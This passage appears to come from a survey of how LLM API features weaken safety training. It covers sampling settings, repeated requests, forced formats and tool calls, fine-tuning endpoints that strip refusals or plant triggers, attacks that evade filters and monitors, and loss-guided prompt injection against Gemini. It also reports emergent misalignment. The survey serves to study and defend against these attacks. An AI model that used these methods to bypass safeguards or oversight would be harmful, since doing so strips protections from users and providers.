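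With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5 also refused more harmless requests than it did over the API, though still fewer than one in 200. A provider's prompt doesn't always improve safety. Sonnet 4.6 behaved appropriately in 92% of child safety conversations over the API but only 85% on claude.ai.

The API column describes a caller who writes no system prompt, while a careful business would add its own safety instructions. Anthropic encourages API customers to do this wherever users may be in distress, but customers may not know what to include. For example, the claude.ai prompt directs people to a working helpline for eating disorders, but over the API the model may still recommend one that has closed. The people most exposed to these gaps are vulnerable users of other companies' products, rather than attackers looking for dangerous information.

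Anthropic was still relying on its system prompt for safety in September 2026. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and that the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt again improved the results.

### Leaks through ordinary conversation

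Users can sometimes get a model to repeat its system prompt just by asking. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues considered this easy to do, even when the prompt told the model not to reveal it. They trained their model to refuse requests for the prompt or for secrets in it, while still answering basic questions such as whether it could browse the web. This training improved the model's defence against extraction by 63%.

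Newer models keep specific secrets well. In one test by Guo and colleagues, an AI tutor's instructions contained the answer to a mathematics problem, and the user tried to extract it. GPT-5-Mini withheld the answer at least 96% of the time before the extra training and 99% afterwards. On Gandalf, a test in which users try to extract a password, it withheld the password at least 98% of the time even before the extra training. But keeping one short secret is easier than hiding the gist of long instructions, which other methods can partly reconstruct from a model's replies or logprobs.

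The harm from a leaked system prompt depends on what it contains. An attacker can use a password immediately, and a competitor might want a company's carefully written instructions. It is less clear how much harm comes from leaking safety rules. Wallace and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that knowing a prompt can help with other attacks. Yet Anthropic publishes its claude.ai prompt, so the protection that prompt gives can't depend on secrecy. Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues compared attackers who had read a prompt with those who had not.

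A leaked prompt is useful mainly for attacking the product that uses it. Someone with an API key can omit that prompt and write their own.

### System messages in mid-conversation

On 28 May 2026, Anthropic began letting API customers add system messages partway through a conversation, starting with Claude Opus 4.8. The main reason was cost. Anthropic can store the processed beginning of a conversation and charge less for reusing it, but customers lose that discount if they edit the original system prompt. Adding a system message at the end leaves the stored part intact. The new message also overrides any earlier system messages it conflicts with, including the original prompt.

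In July, Anthropic let these messages add or remove the tools available to Claude, and in September it introduced messages that last for only one turn. Over the same period, it removed other controls: prefilling with Opus 4.6 in February, changes to the sampling settings with Opus 4.8, and forced tool use with Fable 5.1.

The new control lets API customers place an instruction late in the conversation, with priority over what came before. They could already rewrite the whole system prompt before every request, so its effect is easy to overstate. On the newest models, adding a late instruction also avoids triggering the check on altered conversations.

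The feature also creates a risk for honest customers. If their software copies text from a web page or document into a system message, that text gains the operator's authority, even though an attacker may have written it. Anthropic tells customers to keep such material in tool results. Anthropic's training against hidden instructions can also lead Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to ignore a genuine system message that comes directly after a tool result, because they may treat it as untrusted text.

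Since Opus 4.8, the investigating models in Anthropic's audits have also been able to add system messages partway through a conversation. The audit scores therefore cover this feature but don't separate its effect from that of an ordinary system prompt.

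## Sampling settings, repeated requests and forced output formats

A safety-trained model still has a small probability of answering a harmful request. A caller may be able to get such an answer by changing the sampling settings to make it more likely, repeating the request many times, or requiring an output format that excludes a refusal. Anthropic has withdrawn some of these controls, but its stated reasons concern output quality, not safety.

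### What the sampling settings change

Temperature divides every logit by the same number. At a temperature of 0, the model picks the most likely token each time, which researchers call greedy decoding. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* notes that replies can still vary slightly at this setting.

Two other settings discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. AWS's *Request and Response*, which documents Claude on Amazon's cloud, recommends top-k for removing improbable responses.

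In the three-token example, safety training left the answer, the refusal and everything else with logits of 2, 6 and 0. The settings change the odds as follows:

| Setting | Answer | Refusal | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.03% | 99.97% | Under 0.01% |
| Temperature 1 | 1.8% | 98.0% | 0.2% |
| Temperature 2 | 11.4% | 84.4% | 4.2% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
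| Temperature 1, top-k 2 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% |

Doubling the temperature makes the answer about six times as likely without changing the weights. A developer who tests refusals only at the default setting would miss this. A top-p cut-off of 0.95 removes the answer here because the refusal's probability alone exceeds 0.95, while a top-k cut-off with k of at least 2 keeps the second most likely token however improbable it is.

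*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) searched Llama 3.1 (8B) for harmful replies that the sampling settings made possible. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time with top-k sampling, at every value of k, and notably less often with top-p. Ordinary sampling would not necessarily produce harmful replies 90% of the time.

### From the 2023 study to newer models

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the problem in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. They kept the requests the same and varied only how the models generated text. In their headline result, harmful answers rose from 0% to more than 95% across 11 open-weight models from the LLaMA 2, Vicuna, Falcon and MPT families. They tried many settings for each request and kept the most harmful reply, so the figure reflects both the settings and the repeated attempts.

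Newer models hold up better, at least on a single attempt. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. They reran the prompts that each model had refused under greedy decoding, this time at a temperature of 2, and the models still refused 91.9% of them on average. But when they drew ten replies per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal. Some of these prompts were harmless, so the figures overstate the danger.

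In one of the Qwen models, 43% of the high-temperature replies diverged from the usual refusal within four tokens. About half of those no longer began with a known refusal phrase, and the rest refused in different words. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the opening of a reply.

Howard and colleagues propose a defence that starts each reply with greedy decoding. If the reply begins and continues as a refusal, the software returns it. Otherwise, it discards the reply and samples a new one at the temperature the customer chose. The defence raised the share of surviving refusals to 98.3% and added only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for other prompts. It can't help with a harmful request that the model would answer even under greedy decoding.

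Raising the temperature can make a model's responses to harmful requests less consistent without making them more compliant. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A grader labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. At a temperature of 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests changed label from one seed to another, compared with 12.6% to 23.6% at a temperature of 1. Full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%, which Larsen suggests may be because the replies were less coherent.

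The instability was concentrated in borderline topics. It affected 89% of requests about copyrighted material but none of the 15 about self-harm. Some of it was measurement error, since the grader sometimes gave inconsistent labels.

Other studies disagree about how much temperature matters:

- *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) found that attack success rose with temperature on most models, but some were much more sensitive than others.
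- *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a sharp rise above 0.8 on one benchmark, and milder effects from top-p and top-k.
- *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found only a marginal effect between 0 and 1.6.
- *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* draws no firm conclusion, because its success rates were only 0% to 18%.

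Most of the attacks in *Strong but Brittle* succeeded at any temperature, so changing the setting could do little to raise their success rate. Temperature probably matters most for requests where the model is about as likely to comply as to refuse.

### Asking again

If a model has a 1% chance of complying with a request on each independent draw, the chance that it complies at least once is about 63% over 100 draws (1 − 0.99^100) and about 95% over 300. A test with one attempt per request would measure only the 1% rate.

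This calculation assumes that every request has the same 1% chance. If the model instead always answered one request in 100 and never answered the others, the share answered at least once would be 1% whether each request was tried once or 100 times. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore gives each request its own probability of success. For a given average probability, differences between requests can only lower the share that succeeds at least once, so 63% is an upper limit.

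Howard and colleagues found that about 8% of refusals disappeared in a single draw at a temperature of 2. If every prompt had carried that risk, about 57% would have escaped refusal at least once in ten draws, but the highest measured figure was 38.2%. Some prompts were evidently much more likely to escape refusal than others, although the ten-draw figure counts only coherent replies.

Attempts are not independent at all if every one gives the same reply, as nearly happens with greedy decoding. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate over many attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, which requires randomness in the attacker's wording, the model or its defences. The calculation also fails if the provider notices the repetition and blocks the account.

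The number of attempts can change which attack looks more dangerous. For example, a method that always works on 10% of requests and never on the rest would look ten times as effective after one attempt as a method with a 1% chance on each attempt at any request. After 100 attempts per request, the first method would still have succeeded on only 10% of requests, and the second on about 63%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports such reversals between real attacks and argues that success over many attempts is the better measure of practical risk.

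Grading errors accumulate in the same way. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful answers, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success for about 63% of requests after 100 draws, even if the model never complies. This helps explain why phrase-matching found a success for every plain request that Nguyen and colleagues sent to Llama 2. When the researchers read the 100 replies to each request themselves, they found at least one success for about 42% of the requests, which is still high for unaltered requests at an ordinary temperature. If all the requests had carried equal, independent risks, a failure rate of only about 0.5% per reply would produce that figure, though the researchers caution that their result doesn't establish such a rate.

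### Formats that leave no room for a refusal

Software that reads a model's output needs it in a predictable form. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes small models that write prices as text instead of numbers, leave out required fields or produce broken JSON. Structured output prevents this by checking at every step which tokens the required format allows and setting the logits of all others to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. The reply then fits the format, although its content may still be wrong.

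In the three-token example, suppose the format rules out the refusal. The answer's logit is still 2, but the only other token left has a logit of 0, so the answer's probability rises from 1.8% to 88%. Prefilling also sets the opening of the reply, but a format can constrain all of it. The effect depends heavily on how strict the format is, because the model can still decline in a free-text field.

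Forced tool use has a similar effect. Developers can give a model tools, such as a search function, which it calls by writing out the inputs. Normally the model decides whether to call a tool or reply in text. If the developer forces a call, the model has to write the inputs and can't reply with a refusal instead.

*The Dark Side of Function Calling* (2024) gives three reasons why function calls can get past safety training. Models may have had less safety training on function calls than on chat, the API user can force the model to make a call, and the providers' filters did not act on the harmful material in the calls. To test the second reason, the researchers let the models choose whether to make the call and kept everything else the same. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) extends this work to attacks that build up over several calls.

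*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of structured output. It tested two attacks on 13 models, with GPT-4o as the grader. The first places the harmful request in the format specification, where a filter that checks only the message will miss it. This attack succeeded 95.8% of the time on average on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Screening the format specification as well cut that rate to 7.9%.

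The second attack divides the request between the message and the format, so that neither part looks harmful alone.

| Test of the second attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, no screening of the format | 94.3% to 99.5% |
| The same four models, format screened | 92.7% to 97.8% |
| GPT-4o, no screening | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o, message and format screened together | 75.8% |

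GPT-4o fulfilled 1.2% of the same harmful requests when the researchers sent them plainly. The forced format, which blocks tokens, explains only part of the difference, because the second attack also disguises the request. The model has to infer what the caller wants, and weaker models sometimes failed to. On Llama 3 (8B), the second attack succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 84% for the simpler one.

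Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3 (8B) that its developers had trained to disrupt harmful internal processing as it arises. The simpler attack's success rate fell from 84% to 32%, and the model still produced valid formats for ordinary tasks about as well as before. They also suggest keeping some refusal tokens available under every format, though customers' software would then have to handle an occasional refusal in place of the expected data.

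The researchers informed OpenAI and Google in early 2025, but can't see what either company has changed inside its systems. They left out Claude because Anthropic's API did not offer a comparable feature at the time. It now does, but their results don't show how well Claude resists these attacks. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) reports that forced formats can also lead models to write malicious code.

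### What providers now restrict

Anthropic stopped accepting non-default values of temperature, top-p and top-k with Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026. According to Anthropic, the same rule applies to Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and version 1.0 of its Python software for developers dropped the three settings in August. AI Beat (2026), a technology blog, reports that Anthropic considered the settings a poor way to control output and prompting more reliable. Customers who use Claude through another company may see different behaviour. According to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, ignores the settings for Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error.

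OpenAI has a narrower rule, telling developers in its GPT-6 guide to remove the temperature setting from requests in which the model reasons. Google has been more permissive. In July 2026, Google Cloud's sample code still set both a temperature and a JSON format for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. Its documentation has also advised customers to try a higher temperature if a reply is too generic, too short or a "fallback response".

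Fixing the temperature stops callers from flattening the probabilities, but they can still repeat a request. The 42% result for Llama 2 used a default temperature, so a rule against changing the default would not have prevented it.

Anthropic began rejecting forced tool use on 1 September 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that these models always reason before they answer, and a forced call would skip that step. The model would then reason in the tool's inputs, which lowers the quality of those inputs. The explanation does not mention refusals, but the change may also make them more reliable. Struppek and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B lost most of its resistance to prefilling when they skipped its reasoning, and a forced call on Claude would have skipped reasoning too.

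Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 also reject forced calls, while the older Fable 5 and Opus 5 accept them. Anthropic advises customers to name the tool in their instructions instead, which leaves the model free to decline. On the new models, most customers can still use structured output to require a fixed format for replies and tool inputs, but Fable 5.1 and 5.2 don't offer it to organisations that manage their own encryption keys.

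## Fine-tuning endpoints and the loss of safety training

Fine-tuning gives customers more control than any other API feature, because it changes the weights, which hold the model's safety training. In 2023, researchers removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it for less than 20 cents. Later studies did the same to newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, though the reasons it gives are not about safety.

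### From an uploaded file to a private model

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how customers can fine-tune its GPT-4.1 models. The customer chooses a base model and uploads a file of at least 10 example prompts, each paired with the reply the model should give. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) note in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that OpenAI screens the file and rejects it if too many examples break its usage policies. OpenAI then trains the model on the examples and reports losses during training, which can also leak information. The customer never receives the weights, only a name for the private model, which they use to send it requests as they would to any other model.

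After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including violence, self-harm and illegal activity. If the model fails too many tests in any category, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, has described the same two stages for its service, and doesn't charge for a job that fails because of harmful training data.

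### Why a small update is enough

Training looks for a change Δ to the weights θ that makes the example replies more likely. If the prompts are x1 to xm and the replies are a1 to am, it tries to minimise

L(Δ) = −log p(a1 | x1; θ + Δ) − … − log p(am | xm; θ + Δ)

where p(a | x; θ + Δ) is the probability that the changed model gives reply a to prompt x. This formula has no term for keeping refusals. If the examples include no harmful requests, the model can lose its refusals without any penalty. If they include answers to harmful requests, training works directly against the refusals.

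In that case, the push is strongest where safety training has been most effective. As in the analysis by Lyu and colleagues, the push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. In the three-token example, safety training left the answer with a probability of 0.018, so a training example containing the answer gives a push of 0.982, close to the maximum. If the update raises the answer's logit from 2 to 5 and lowers the refusal's from 6 to 3, the answer's probability rises to 0.88. The model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the update mainly has to change the first few tokens of the reply, where safety training has most of its effect.

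Providers often change only a small part of the model. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + B A

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training so few numbers can still be enough to remove refusals, which in many models depend heavily on a single direction in the internal state.

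### The 2023 experiments

The classic study is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and Llama 2 Chat (7B) on their own computers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that received the worst score.

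| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 Chat (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples designed to weaken refusals, with no openly harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another harmless set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

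The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. After five weight updates on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 refused half as often, although its developers had used vastly more data to train it to refuse. OpenAI's screening at the time stopped none of these fine-tuning jobs.

The results for harmless data matter most to ordinary customers, who could weaken a model's refusals without knowing it. The researchers suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. The damage was consistently among the worst for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Unusually aggressive training settings increased the damage.

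Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always weaken safety training. In *No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o fulfilled 8.6% of harmful requests before ordinary fine-tuning on a harmless dataset and 4.3% afterward. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had begun to moderate fine-tuned models more strictly. If so, the filters around the model could be hiding damage to its weights.

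A provider can also add its own refusal examples to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of these to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better. None of the mixtures restored the model's original level of safety.

### Narrow training with broad effects

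Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that don't appear in the fine-tuning data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to a broad set of questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect and found that it wasn't limited to code. Training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance made it broadly misaligned, more so than training it on insecure code. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This makes screening difficult, because a filter for harmful content is unlikely to reject slightly wrong advice about cars.

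The effect varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule, but found no convincing case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. A provider therefore probably can't prevent the problem just by adjusting the schedule.

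Attempts to fix emergent misalignment may only conceal it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common interventions, a model that behaves well on ordinary questions can still behave badly in contexts that resemble its training data. For GPT-4o models trained partly on insecure code, adding coding-related context to unrelated questions raised the rate of misaligned answers. A model could therefore pass a safety test made up only of ordinary questions and still misbehave in the setting its customer built it for.

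### Attacks on newer models

By early 2025, OpenAI's defences had improved. Kazdan and colleagues found that OpenAI blocked their openly harmful dataset. They also found that after two older attacks using harmless-looking data, GPT-4o fulfilled only 1.3% and 6% of harmful requests, less than before fine-tuning.

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to attack nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. They scored the models' replies to 60 harmful prompts from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible to someone seeking harm). Replies from models fine-tuned with their strongest method consistently scored close to 1. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock, which the researchers used to access Claude, screened the training data but didn't stop the attacks. Google's Vertex AI didn't screen the data.

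An average fine-tuning job on these commercial models cost about $50 and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. After fine-tuning, three of the four OpenAI models that the researchers checked kept roughly their original scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Prompt-based attacks often make a model's answers worse, so fine-tuning may be more useful to someone who needs correct answers to difficult questions.

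Murphy and colleagues report that newer models were sometimes more vulnerable. Attackers who face screening must hide their harmful examples among harmless ones, which normally weakens the attack. This dilution lowered the harmfulness score by about 50 points out of 100 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but by only 10 to 20 on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. A screening threshold that protects one model may therefore be too lenient for its successor. The researchers advise providers to assume that releasing any fine-tunable model also releases an equally capable version without safeguards.

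*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that briefly training a model just before it answers can also remove its refusals, including when the training is done through a commercial fine-tuning endpoint.

### An opening written by the original model

If an attack works mainly by changing how replies begin, a provider can counter it by taking control of the beginning. Kazdan and colleagues divide the probability of a harmful reply into two parts:

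P(harm) = P(harm | refusal) × P(refusal) + P(harm | no refusal) × P(no refusal)

Here "refusal" means that the reply opens with one. One attack using harmless-looking data cut the share of replies from Llama 3 (8B) that opened with a refusal from about 91% to 17%. But the model still rarely went on to give harmful content after a refusal. The measured figures give

0.05 × 0.173 + 0.873 × 0.827 ≈ 0.73

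which matches the attack's measured success rate of 73%. Nearly all of the harm comes from replies that don't open with a refusal.

In the defence, the original model writes roughly the first sentence of every reply, and the fine-tuned model continues from there. This works like prefilling, except that the provider supplies a safe opening instead of the attacker supplying a harmful one. It reduced attack success rates from between 37% and 79% to about the level before fine-tuning, and performed about as well as screening the replies with a separate classifier. However, the provider has to run two models for each reply, and customers lose control of the first sentence, which they may have wanted to customise.

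The same researchers also found an attack that this defence does not stop. It succeeded on 57% of harmful requests to GPT-4o and 72% of those to Claude Haiku, and OpenAI paid them a bug bounty for it.

### The limits of checking examples one by one

Some early screening was poor. In 2023, OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 openly harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used, and 21 of the 100 answers. GPT-4 gave all 100 examples its worst score, so a better filter would have caught them. But GPT-4 flagged none of the ten examples designed to weaken refusals without openly harmful content.

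Davies and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, argue that no improvement in the filter can fully solve this. They studied pointwise defences, which judge each training example or each later exchange on its own. A model can word a harmless answer in many ways, and an attacker can hide information in the choice of wording. The harm then lies only in the pattern across examples. If the provider's rules allow every example, and the original model could plausibly have written every reply, a pointwise filter can't reject them without also rejecting ordinary customers' data.

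The researchers tested two versions of this idea on GPT-4o through OpenAI's endpoint, using harmful multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright violation, and both passed OpenAI's screening. They also built their own monitors, which checked each exchange with the fine-tuned model for rule-breaking and anything suspicious. For comparison, they ran two older attacks that hide harmful content in encoded text. The table shows the share of questions that the models answered correctly without a refusal or a block.

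| Attack | Explosives, no monitor | Explosives, both monitors | Copyright, no monitor | Copyright, both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack, first version | 98.4% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| New attack, second version | 98.4% | 82.0% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Encoded text, first method | 62.3% | 16.4% | 100% | 28.2% |
| Encoded text, second method | 90.2% | 34.4% | 94.9% | 23.1% |

The monitors blocked most of the encoded attacks because the text looked odd, but they blocked few of the new ones. The researchers attribute those few blocks to mistakes by the monitors.

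The practical threat is smaller than these percentages suggest. Choosing one of four options conveys at most two bits of information, far less than written instructions would, and the researchers left written answers to future work. They do not consider their attack the most practical one. It matters because it shows that checking examples one at a time is not a sufficient defence, however accurate the filter. The researchers call for methods that examine many examples together, but they also show that an attacker can make patterns across examples harder to find.

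### Testing the finished model

A provider can test the fine-tuned model instead of judging it by its training data, but a fixed set of test questions can miss harmful behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. In one of the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo gave replies with the worst harmfulness score to only 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger, close to the original model's 1.8%. When the requests contained the trigger, which only the attacker knew, the rate was 63.3%.

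Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, therefore used an AI agent that could adapt its safety tests to each job based on what it found. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run these tests. It gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on eight attacks that ordinary moderation of the data could not detect, and on five harmless jobs.

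| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected with no false alarms | Attacks detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| The training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| All the tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits with data and questions, reviewed by another agent | 49.4% | 50.7% |

With all the tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It could work out a code from the training data and question the model in that code.

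The 56.2% detection rate depends heavily on allowing one false alarm. The researchers audited each of the five harmless jobs 20 times, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm in 100 audits. Raising the threshold enough to avoid it reduced detection to 6.2%. Pooling ten audits looks more dependable, since it caught almost half the attacks with no false alarms, but five harmless jobs are too few to represent the variety of jobs that real customers submit.

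Even a true false-alarm rate of 1% could be a problem if attacks are rare. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious. The auditor would catch about 56 of these and wrongly flag about 999 harmless jobs, so only about 1 in 19 flagged jobs would be malicious. The provider would need to review flagged jobs further before blocking anyone.

Some of the false alarms in the study were partly justified, because harmless training had slightly weakened the model's refusals. For example, a model trained on a little-used language sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. A capable auditor may also get past the refusals of a normal model and wrongly attribute this to the fine-tuning.

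Customers have also complained about false alarms in OpenAI's existing checks. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported failing the safety tests with the same data and settings that had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had issued an update to prevent this. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer complained that OpenAI had rejected harmless training files as unsafe without explaining why. These are only anecdotes, but they show that a customer may lose a working product to a false alarm and have no idea what to change.

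### Monitoring the model in use

A provider can also monitor the model's internal state whenever a customer uses the model. Youstra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, using versions of Llama 3.1 (70B), some fine-tuned to answer harmful requests in cipher and others for harmless purposes. They trained a linear probe to recognise harmful requests from the model's internal state, whether or not the text was encoded.

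| Monitor | Accuracy on seven kinds of encoded attack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool, reading the text | 0% to 0.2% |
| A separate leading model, told to look for codes | 45.8% to 100% |
| The fine-tuned model, judging the requests itself | 87.4% to 99.9% |
| The probe | 96.8% to 100% |

The probe was also at least 99.6% accurate on models fine-tuned for harmless purposes. It was between 96.8% and 99.5% accurate on three codes that were not in its training data, including one from a new family. A probe trained only on plain text did much worse on new codes, but adding a single family of codes to its training data greatly improved its accuracy.

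The probe has an advantage over a text filter because the model has to decode a request before answering it, and the decoded meaning leaves traces in the model's internal state. The probe also takes little compute to run, but Youstra and colleagues did not test it against attackers who knew about it and tried to evade it.

Antonelli and colleagues propose a simpler check that the provider can run as soon as fine-tuning ends. The provider keeps a private set of harmful answers and measures how likely the model is to produce them before and after fine-tuning. A large increase suggests that fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. The check worked against the researchers' own basic attacks, but they doubt it would withstand an attacker who adapted to it.

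None of these studies tested its method against the attack that Davies and colleagues designed to evade pointwise screening. Youstra and colleagues left that test for later work, and the eight attacks in the auditing study did not include Davies and colleagues' attack. There is good evidence that examining the finished model catches many attacks that data screening misses, but not yet that it catches the attacks that screening is least able to detect.

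### OpenAI closes its endpoint

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was ending self-serve fine-tuning in stages. From that day, organisations that had never used it could no longer start jobs. On 2 July, the restriction extended to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI plans to retire versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026. A model that someone has fine-tuned for harmful purposes could therefore outlast the fine-tuning endpoint, so OpenAI will still need to monitor how customers use fine-tuned models.

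In an email to developers, OpenAI attributed the closure to falling demand. It explained that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The quoted explanation does not mention safety, and one customer on the developer forum guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money (*OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*). The closure will still prevent new attacks through this endpoint, which screening and testing had failed to do.

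Other companies still offered fine-tuning after the May announcement. Sawers reported that customers could fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft also still offered fine-tuning for some OpenAI models, under a separate timetable. In February, Microsoft (2026) had given customers until 31 March to start fine-tuning GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini. It planned to keep training available for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until it retired the base models, and to let customers run the resulting models for another year. Customers can also still fine-tune open-weight models themselves.

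## Training losses, reasoning text and refusal labels

An API often returns more than the model's answer. Fine-tuning services report training losses, some models show part of their reasoning, and a refusal may come with a label that gives the reason. Researchers have built attacks that use training losses or displayed reasoning, but there is much less evidence on whether refusal labels help an attacker.

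### What a training loss reveals

A fine-tuning service reports the training loss so that customers can tell whether training is working. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the example replies. For a single example with prompt x and reply a, it is

loss = −log p(a | x)

The loss is a log-probability with the sign reversed. In the three-token example, safety training left the answer with a probability of 0.018, so a training example containing the answer has a loss of about 4.02. The refusal has a probability of 0.98, so an example containing it has a loss of about 0.02. If a different prompt raised the answer's probability to 0.05, its loss would fall to 3.00.

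OpenAI returns logprobs for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position in a chat reply, but the training loss covers any reply the customer puts in the training file, even one the model is unlikely to write. A provider that withholds logprobs can therefore leak similar information through its fine-tuning service.

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with prompt injection attacks on Google's Gemini models. For example, when a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, hidden text in it might make the assistant send the user's other emails to the attacker. The researchers used the reported losses to guide an automated search for more effective wording, much as earlier attacks had used logprobs. They used the fine-tuned copy only to obtain these measurements. The finished attack works on the ordinary Gemini model, so the victims are other people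 who use products built on it.

On PurpleLlama, a public benchmark for prompt injection, the attacks succeeded between 65% and 82% of the time. Wording that the researchers developed against one Gemini model also worked fairly often on others. Gemini sometimes told the user that a hidden comment was trying to override its behaviour, so the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it produced the attacker's chosen output with no such warning. The losses were noisy but accurate enough to guide the search.

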